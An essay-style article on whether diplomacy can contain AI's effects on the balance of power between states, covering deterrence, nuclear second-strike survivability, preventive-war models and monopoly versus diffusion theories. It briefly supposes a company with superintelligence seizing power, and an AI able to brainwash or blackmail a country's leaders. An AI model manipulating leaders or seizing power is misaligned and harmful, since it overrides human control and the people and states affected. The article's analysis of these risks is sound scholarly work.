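# AI and the Balance of Power Between States: Can Existing Diplomacy Contain the Strategic Effects?

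## What the balance of power is and what diplomacy is asked to contain

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological strength among states. The phrase also refers to the tendency of states to combine against any one of them that threatens to dominate the rest, as European coalitions did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may alter the distribution, because a state that can automate scientific research, military planning or much of its economy could gain strength faster than rivals that cannot. Governments and scholars disagree about how large the change will be and whether existing diplomacy, from arms treaties to hotlines, can prevent it from leading to war or to one state dominating the others.

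Balancing is only a tendency. No coalition stopped Rome in the Mediterranean or the state of Qin in ancient China, and historians still argue over whether balancing in Europe prevented more wars than it caused. Governments nevertheless plan around it. According to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2025), the United States, in its 2025 National Security Strategy, gave up the idea of global dominance and pledged to prevent any other state from dominating the world or any region.

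*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and slow shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant shipping. It let captains determine their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a label for the whole AI competition because AI, too, is a general-purpose technology. This also makes AI harder to negotiate over than missiles, since a state that limits its AI may also give up medicines and economic growth.

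### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. The exact threshold is disputed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this standard leaves unclear which tasks count and what "most" means.

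Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Genewein and colleagues require that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The word now has a second use in Washington. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that all US documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) noted that the term already meant something else. An executive order gave federal agencies the same instruction, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some of them still writing "AI" in December. An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean only an ordinary chatbot.

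Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Pruet and colleagues ask whether compute will become a decisive national resource, so that a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make discoveries decisively faster. They treat the answer as unknown.

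### How states frighten one another without meaning to

No government stands above states to protect them, so each state looks after its own safety, and the steps it takes often make others less safe. The classic account of this security dilemma, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), contrasts it with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars.

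The naval rivalry before the First World War is the best example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about invasion, but in any quarrel the British navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its overseas trade. The Germans knew that Britain could use its fleet to coerce them, whatever the British intended.

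Jervis thought the security dilemma was most severe when leaders did not understand it. A government sure of its own peaceful intentions assumes that its rival is equally sure of them, and so takes the rival's rearmament as proof of aggression. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as the British did in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they treated Hitler as the insecure ruler of an aggrieved country. The security dilemma does not imply that every rival is merely frightened, so a government that sees another building data centres still has to judge what they are for.

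### Deterrence, second-strike forces and strategic stability

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A state can threaten punishment, or it can make an attack unlikely to succeed, which strategists call denial. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares denial to securing a parked car, where cameras, locks and an empty back seat send the thief to an easier target.

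Among nuclear-armed states, punishment has carried most of the weight, and it works only if the weapons that would deliver it can survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the point against the common opinion of the 1950s, which held that a handful of bombs on each side would be enough to keep the peace. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, took up a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. What deters is the ability to strike second. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force meant to do that: it must

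1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the enemy's attack,
3. allow leaders to make the decision to retaliate and communicate it,
4. reach enemy territory,
5. get through the air defences, and
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force that clears all the hurdles is a second-strike force. Several countries rely mainly on submarines to clear the second hurdle, because an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find.

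Much of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could help an attacker overcome one of these hurdles. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century at the old rate, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of the twelve missile submarines it now plans. The speedup is an assumption rather than a forecast, and they note that nobody has confirmed the materials breakthroughs that would make one promising kind of detector practical.

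Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for new arms. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) traces both incentives to the fear that the other side might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Within minutes or days, a state with this fear can fire or put its forces on alert. Within months, it can move weapons it already has, as Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike. Over years, it can build more weapons. Acton argues that such fears can turn a crisis into war once politics has brought the two sides close to it, but does not claim that they are the main cause of war.

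The term "stability" has never had one agreed meaning. *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990) uses it narrowly, for agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), this was the first use of the term that both governments had agreed on. Russian officials have since stretched it to cover imbalances in conventional forces, and Acton found Chinese writers who doubted that it could apply at all between powers as unequal as China and the United States then were. Diplomats who promise each other "stability" in talks on AI may therefore mean different things by it.

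### Five families of tools

Arms control is any agreed restraint between rivals on making, having, deploying or using a military capability. In the standard account of the Cold War, the superpowers sought stability by limiting the weapons best suited to destroying the other side's nuclear forces, along with the defences that could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions whether American policymakers followed that logic. Diplomacy also includes tools outside arms control, and for AI, all of these tools can be grouped into five families.

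- Binding limits with inspection: states agree to cap, ban or give up a capability, and let one another check.
- Export controls and nonproliferation: states that have a capability, or the ingredients for it, keep it from spreading to others.
- Hotlines and notification: rivals keep a line open and warn one another of tests, exercises and accidents, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack.
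- Declarations and norms: governments announce what they will or will not do, usually without inspection or penalty.
- Scientific or consultative bodies: experts or officials meet regularly to establish facts, settle complaints and prepare rules.

Real agreements mix them. In their 1990 statement, the Soviet and American governments promised on-site inspection, a yearly exchange of information about planned forces, and measures to prevent dangerous incidents. They also called on other states to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

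The families differ in how much they require of a rival. Binding limits require the most, since a state must accept both the restraint and the inspectors. Declarations require little, but they leave clear gaps. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* for the Arms Control Association, describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, but objects that governments have agreed on no definitions and no means of holding one another to account. Export controls, by contrast, do not need the rival's consent, so a state can adopt them quickly. The rival may see them as an effort to hold it back, which would worsen the security dilemma.

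### Three tests

Whether these tools can contain the strategic effects of AI depends on the answers to three questions.

*Does AI shift relative power far and fast enough to unsettle rivals?* If every major state gained at about the same rate, diplomacy would have little to contain. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a state with time to respond has less reason to act rashly. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind, and ask when the weaker would attack. If the benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country has little motive to attack, since war would leave it worse off than waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, attacking now may look better than being helpless later, especially because the leader cannot credibly promise to leave its future strength unused (the commitment problem). Feedback could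 make the abrupt case more likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of safeguards built into AI chips, observes that an early lead in AI may help its holder develop better AI sooner.

The same study separates two assurances that rivals might want from each other. The first is that AI will not much change the overall balance among the major states. The second, more modest assurance is that the balance may change but no state's sovereignty or nuclear deterrent will come under threat. These differ greatly, because a country could fall well behind in wealth and still have nuclear-armed submarines that no one can find. The most extreme change in the balance would give one state what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

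Strategic arguments and formal models help apply this test by tracing how a lead might grow and when the weaker side would prefer to fight, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about the pace of AI. Comparisons with earlier technologies show how long other leads lasted. The firmest evidence comes from observing economies, battlefields and cyber operations, though it covers only the systems that states have used so far. Wargames provide some evidence of how officials might react to a shift, and those reactions can be out of proportion to its real size.

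Arms control assumes that enemies can both gain from a bargain, because one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling. How hard the bargain is to reach depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. Jervis set out the main possibilities with two simple games in which each player either cooperates (holds back) or defects (arms).

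| Rank | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Both hold back | I arm, you hold back |
| Second | I arm, you hold back | Both hold back |
| Third | Both arm | Both arm |
| Worst | I hold back, you arm | I hold back, you arm |

In the Stag Hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and only mistrust prevents it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would rather cheat, so a single round ends with both armed. Restraint becomes reasonable only if the players expect to keep dealing with each other. Much of the argument over AI is about which game governments are playing. A state that expects winning to bring dominance is in the Prisoner's Dilemma or something worse, while one that fears an uncontrolled race above all is closer to the Stag Hunt.

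The bottom row is the same in both games, and Jervis held that fear of landing there drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. The prospects for limits on AI therefore depend on how fast it progresses. If a few months of cheating could yield a decisive lead, even a government that wants restraint will hesitate to restrain itself first. By the same reasoning, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would be safer if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened shelters, because a less vulnerable rival would be calmer.

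Formal models bear most directly on this test because they show which rankings and beliefs make restraint worthwhile, but they cannot show which rankings real governments hold. The evidence for that comes from past bargains, players' choices in wargames and states' conduct in current talks. Public statements are weaker evidence. Trump told the United Nations in the same September speech that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Walker reported, but leaders also make such statements to please voters and to win better terms.

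*Could limits be checked and enforced?* Two governments that both want a limit may still refuse it because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. Verification can help even when it is imperfect. Jervis conceded that no inspector can guarantee what a rival will want in ten years, but inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning. Negotiators can get some of the same effect by splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little damage.

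AI looks hard to inspect because it is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilian and military ends, and because its owners can copy it perfectly. Pruet and colleagues add that important discoveries made inside a small data centre might be essentially invisible from outside. The chips and power supply of a very large data centre are harder to hide, which is why many verification proposals start with compute.

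Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Jervis wrote in an essay on arms control that nothing short of a world government could eliminate the possibility of war. Without one, there is also no police force to act when a state breaks its word, so the other parties have to respond themselves by imposing sanctions, leaving the agreement or building what they had given up. Technical studies can establish whether a method would catch a violation in principle. To judge whether governments will let inspectors in, and what they will do when inspectors find something, we have to look at the history of nuclear, naval and chemical agreements and the record of AI diplomacy to date.

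## Arguments about how AI shifts power between states

A state that uses AI well could grow richer, do science faster, buy weapons more cheaply, break into its rivals' computers, make decisions sooner and find things its enemies have hidden. Strategists broadly agree on these benefits, but they disagree about whether the country that would gain most is the one that first builds the most advanced AI or the one that makes the best use of AI that many others also have.

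### How AI could add to a state's strength

A richer state can pay for more of everything, including weapons. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing about fourfold a year, a run of that size is five to six years away.

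Research is a more direct route to military strength. In 2016 the United States spent about $78 billion on defence research, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Rivals could not match that, but if AI did much of the research, a state might need chips and electricity more than generations of trained scientists. A discovery can also free a country from dependence on others. After German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, Germany needed far less imported saltpetre for its explosives.

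Discoveries still have to be put into practice. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. If AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to reorganise its training and command, which takes thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Fearon doubts that any intelligence, however great, could eliminate those conflicts.

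Of the ways AI could shift power between states, Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, most stresses cheaper force. Carrying a crew makes a weapon large and fairly slow, and it has to be able to come home. Uncrewed weapons can be small, cheap and disposable, so an army can buy far more of them. No human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones, so software has to do it. Cheap chips inside each drone also make it less dependent on radio links that an enemy can jam. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had already suggested that AI could reverse the trend since the Second World War towards buying fewer, better weapons. Ferguson wants Western governments to spend heavily on such forces, and discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups.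 Fearon guesses that all this firepower would favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory.

States can use AI to look for weaknesses in their enemies' software and their own. If both sides improve equally, Fearon expects commanders to trust their own systems less, since any failure might be the work of an intruder, and to hesitate before starting complicated operations. That would make war a little less likely. A one-sided advantage would be more dangerous, because a state that could close its own gaps while shutting down its enemy's communications would have a much better chance in a conventional campaign, at least for a short time.

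Better AI planning could give a state a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe operations that look attractive for several moves and go wrong only later, as changes to an army's supply lines often do. Suppose one side's software can reliably plan ten moves ahead and the other's only six. The first side can then set traps that take effect on the eighth move, and its rival will fall into them. A capable AI may also uncover technical secrets without spying, by making the same discoveries independently. Britain's signals intelligence agency, for example, invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication online, and kept it secret, but outsiders invented it independently and published it years later.

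Faster decisions can also be worse. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options drawn up by an algorithm and overlook any others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) recounts how a Soviet warning system falsely signaled an American missile attack in 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be greatest early on, when people think a new technology works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little. A state that rushes AI into its command posts could therefore become weaker for a time.

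### The inventor's monopoly

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Few analysts put it so baldly, but Pruet and colleagues point to two widely read works, *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), which explore how a small lead could become a decisive one. The argument has four steps:

1. One country's developers build AI that can do AI research.
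2. That AI helps to build a better one, which does still better research, so the lead grows.
3. The government turns the lead into new military technology.
4. It uses the technology to disarm or coerce its rivals before they catch up.

After the fourth step, the country has a decisive strategic advantage. Pruet and colleagues support the argument by observing that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing all at once, so the first developer to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many.

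A monopoly also has to last, and in 2018 Horowitz gave two conditions that would help it do so. The most useful military AI might have little in common with civilian products, or the computing might cost too much for all but the richest countries and companies. The second condition protects the inventor less than it seems to, because training a model takes much more hardware than running it, so a rival that steals the finished model avoids most of the expense.

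The older technologies that Pruet and colleagues describe only partly support this theory. The telegraph let mid-nineteenth-century commanders direct distant armies almost instantly. Steamships carried European troops up rivers, and quinine protected them from malaria. Like the marine chronometer, these inventions greatly helped bring other continents under European power. But no single European state kept any of them to itself, so the gap opened between countries that could adopt the whole set and those that could not.

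### Power through diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that come out ahead are usually those that spread new technologies through their whole economies, not those that dominate a few new industries. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding attributes Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through its entire economy rather than to its cotton mills. Germany later led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by putting machine tools into many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and its output per person rose to about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s. Japan then fell back because computers spread more widely and quickly through American businesses.

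According to Ding, the winners have education systems that produce many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists. Ding thinks this puts the United States in a good position to win the contest to spread AI, and regards Washington's efforts to stop inventions leaking to China as a distraction.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is a roundtable in which reviewers raised several objections to Ding's book. Daniel Drezner complained that the theory identifies the decisive technologies only in hindsight and largely leaves out politics. Ding replied that researchers can spot such technologies early by counting the fields of invention in which patents mention them. Another difficulty is that an invention takes decades to have its full effect on productivity. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be different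 because it replaces workers, so that its ability to copy itself drives its spread. If so, the delay could shrink and a large supply of human engineers would matter less. Ding's historical cases offer little evidence about this possibility, because no earlier machine could do the engineers' work.

Horowitz reaches a similar view by studying armies and navies. The British invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but had the world's best battleships, and at first used the carrier's planes to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval war. Horowitz warned that the United States could repeat the British mistake, and cited its refusal to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself, as an early sign. According to Ferguson, the US Navy's first carrier-borne drones got clearance for small-scale production only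 in May 2026. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's many civilian uses to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas.

Ferguson says that AI strongly favours large powers, but much of the essay's evidence concerns organisation. Ferguson attributes Ukraine's ability to hold off a much larger Russia to drone makers that work directly with front-line units and change their products within weeks. The essay lists four sources of military strength apart from nuclear weapons: drone factories, AI and its data centres, training data from real combat, and the political ability to use these despite resistance from established interests. China looks like the most obvious winner by these criteria, although it has fought no war since 1979 and lacks combat data. Ding and Ferguson disagree about China partly because Ding counts engineers and business software, while Ferguson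 counts factories.

A country can also adopt AI too carelessly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, describes five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in military and intelligence work, and to avoid a collapse of safety standards that ends in disaster. In the long run, what counts is the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the first country to adopt advanced AI gains 10 units a year and loses 5 to these problems, while a more careful country starts two years later, gains 8 and loses 1. The careful country catches up in total benefit seven years after the first country starts, and then leads. These invented numbers illustrate Jackson's case for treating resilience as a source of national strength. The case fails if the first country can use those seven years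 to make its rival unable to compete.

The two theories have different consequences for diplomacy. If AI leads to a monopoly, only a few governments have to agree on limits, but each has a strong incentive to cheat. If AI spreads easily, there is less to gain from cheating, but many more parties have to agree. Ferguson thinks AI weapons have already spread beyond control, since drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and open-source models are widely available and easy to hide.

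### What a lead of six months is worth

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress speeds itself up. In a simple example, two states follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. The leader's capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after twelve months, whether progress is steady or self-accelerating. In the steady case, capability rises by the same amount every month. In the self-accelerating case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

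| Month | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 18 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 8.00 | 2.83 |
| 22.5 | 2.88 | 2.38 | 16.00 | 3.36 |
| 23.25 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 32.00 | 3.67 |

Under steady progress, the leader stays half a unit ahead, so its proportional advantage falls from a third to about a fifth. Under acceleration, the same six-month lead grows into a nearly ninefold advantage. The proportional gap widens only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If capability doubled every year, the leader would always be 41 per cent ahead.

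They cannot do so indefinitely, because chips, power stations and experiments take time. Nobody knows how far capability would rise before these limits took hold. Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research", which is the first step of the monopoly argument. But the follower in the table still reaches every level six months after the leader. The value of even a huge six-month advantage depends on what a state can do in that time, and much of that depends on factories and armies, which take longer than a few weeks to double.

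Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger, since competitors cut corners on safety and security. The example counts somewhat against Kreps. A spy agency that misjudges a rival's position by six months makes a small mistake under steady progress, but late in the accelerating case it misjudges the rival's strength by a factor of nine.

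### Could a state that fell behind still retaliate?

Even a ninefold lead might not let one state conquer another that has a second-strike force. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it stop building weapons. Fearon writes that a war between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, while a nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk.

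To escape this, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or intercept any that were launched. AI would have to help with several tasks, and the weaker state could respond to each.

| Source of protection | What the attacker would have to do | How the weaker state could respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarines | Find every one at sea, keep track of them all and strike them together | Deploy decoys, or move submarines to large inland lakes |
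| Mobile missiles | Pick out launchers from images and other signals faster than they can move | Use decoys and choose routes at random |
| Bombers and buried weapons | Find hidden aircraft and underground stores | Keep some aircraft in the air and spread out the stores |
| Command systems | Break in and block launch orders long enough to destroy the weapons | Disconnect the systems from outside networks and keep codes on paper |
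| Missiles that survive | Intercept almost all of them | Use missiles that manoeuvre, nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled in beforehand |

The first task seems the most likely to be changed by an unexpected scientific advance. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and Pruet and colleagues report long-standing efforts to use AI to pick that signal out of the noise and combine it with other signals. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances but must be kept very cold. If AI helped chemists find a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures, a state could more easily spread detectors across large areas of ocean.

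The attack has to succeed against nearly everything at once, so finding some of the submarines would not be enough. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 separate weapons and has a 99 per cent chance against each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, and one surviving missile can destroy a city. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds of such an operation, because it would have thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test or rehearse. The analyst Edward Geist goes further, arguing from theoretical computer science that combining so many sensor readings in the face of deception may be beyond any computer. Fearon's case does not depend on this claim.

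Command systems matter so much because one failure in them could disable many weapons together. An intruder who blocked every launch order could keep submarines from firing without having to find them. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. States can also arrange to retaliate without normal orders. Horowitz reports that, by most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Such arrangements make a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

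Fearon's argument is persuasive for large, varied and well-protected arsenals, but weaker for a state with few weapons or poor communications. It also assumes that the defender has time to respond, and some responses, such as building submarines, take years. Fearon accepts that AI could temporarily improve a first strike's chances of success, and that efforts to restore safety could be dangerous. Asked to imagine AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, Fearon offers no defence against it, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

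Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government might launch a preventive attack merely because it feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it. A state can discourage such an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or by threatening punishment, and Mueller adds a third method, offering the rival benefits such as shared technology. Threats of punishment are least convincing against sabotage that nobody can trace. In the 2026 article, Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to hand nuclear tasks to unreliable AI, while less confident ones may do so to react faster. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence yet to test this prediction.

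The threat of retaliation also protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to defend. A country with safe submarines could still lose a disputed island, its export markets or its influence over its neighbours. Fearon expects the gravest harm from AI to come instead from small groups that acquire biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

### Companies as holders of power

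The most advanced AI belongs mainly to companies, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts the $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with private American investment of more than $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than officials do, so a government may not know what its own country can do with AI.

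This makes it hard to say whether an American lead in AI belongs to the American state. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Segal reads this as an attempt to punish Anthropic and frighten other companies. The dispute also showed how much the two depended on each other. In China, Segal finds the Communist Party clearly in command and considers that stability an advantage.

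Segal thinks companies could cut weaker states off from computing or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation, and a company with superintelligence might even seize power. But data centres stand on some state's territory and depend on its electricity and courts, so a company would have to overcome its host state before it could rival any other state.

Companies may also be useful to diplomats. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control works poorly for a dual-use technology like AI because inspectors would have to see a state's most valuable secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. A government that gains from hiding its military AI would have less reason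 to want the cartel.

### The chances of middle powers

The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states do not expect to lead in every part of AI. Segal writes that they hope to become indispensable in one part, such as chips or energy, and to gain more from using AI than others gain from inventing it. This strategy assumes that the diffusion theory is right. In 2018 Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow closely if civilian AI drove military progress. The strategy would fail if AI became self-improving, and Segal concludes that these middle powers would then never catch up. Pruet and colleagues warn that countries unable to catch up could become militarily irrelevant unless international agreements protected them.

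Buying or copying good AI would not be enough. Ferguson expects many second-rank states to acquire formidable drones but names Western Europe as a clear loser, because its defence industry is obsolete and it makes few drones. Ferguson thinks a close partnership with Ukraine could change that.

The nuclear objection offers most of these countries little reassurance. Britain, France and India can threaten to retaliate with their own nuclear weapons, but Germany, Japan and South Korea have none and rely on an American promise to defend them. If AI left them far behind and they came to doubt that promise, they would have a stronger reason to build nuclear weapons.

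## Formal models of racing, preventive war and restraint

War is wasteful, so two governments that knew how a war would end could both do better by agreeing on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they so often fail to agree. The first is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength and resolve, so the two disagree about who would win. AI could make such disagreements more common, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software running inside it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot trust a rising rival's promises even when both agree about who would win. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several causes of war that scholars had treated separately.

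Formal models express these arguments mathematically. A modeller has to state what each side wants, knows and can do, so readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### Why a declining state might attack

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war over it. One of them is building advanced AI, which will raise its chance to 0.8. A war would cost each side 0.1.

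If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting and will accept no less in a peaceful settlement. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining state, so it prefers to attack now. The rising state would promise it 0.45 to avoid the war, but once its chance of winning reached 0.8, it would gain by breaking the promise.

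| | War costs 0.1 each | War costs 0.2 each | War costs 0.1 each, and a treaty caps the rise at 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declining state's return from war now | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The most it can get by waiting | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Its choice | Attack | Wait | Wait |

The declining state attacks whenever the shift in the chance of victory is larger than the two sides' combined war costs. In the first case the shift is 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. High enough costs remove the motive, and so does a treaty that sufficiently limits the shift. Any cap below 0.7 on the rising state's chance of victory would be enough, so the treaty does not have to freeze the balance of power. But the rising state would gain by secretly breaking the cap, so the declining state needs some way to verify compliance.

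The example assumes that the two states divide nothing until the rise is complete, but the rising state could offer compensation in the meantime. Suppose they also have a prize of 1 to divide today, and a war today would settle both divisions. Fighting would give the declining state half of each prize, less the cost of war, for a total of 0.9. If the rising state hands over at least 0.6 today, the declining state does at least as well by keeping the peace, even though it will get only 0.3 tomorrow. But once tomorrow's prize is worth more than about 2.3 times today's, even all of today's prize is too little compensation. A lead in AI that lasted for decades could make the future prize that large.

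The rising state could also try to make its promise believable. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, if they expect to be able to punish it severely enough. A decisive strategic advantage would take away the rivals' ability to do so. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Mueller also warns that the methods conflict, because a country that protects its AI facilities as well as possible cannot also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

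### Attacking to prevent a monopoly or to keep one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, and found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

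The state about to fall behind has more to fear, but its decision to attack also depends on the cost of fighting, the chance that an attack would succeed and how certain the shift in power is. Suppose a state without AGI expects its chance of victory to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 if its rival gets AGI first. If war costs each side 0.1, it would attack, because attacking now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth at most 0.2. If it sees only an even chance that AGI will have this effect, waiting is worth up to 0.4 on average, and the motive to attack disappears. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it is less uncertain about the shift. If its chance of victory is 0.9 and will fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up, it would attack, because attacking is worth 0.8 and waiting at most 0.6.

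The comparison also shows how much leaders' beliefs matter. The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from the paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Experts can explain to policymakers how much powerful AI might change the world, or mostly keep quiet and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Mueller advises the country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. The US government would find this hard, because AI companies have a much louder voice and exaggeration helps them attract investment.

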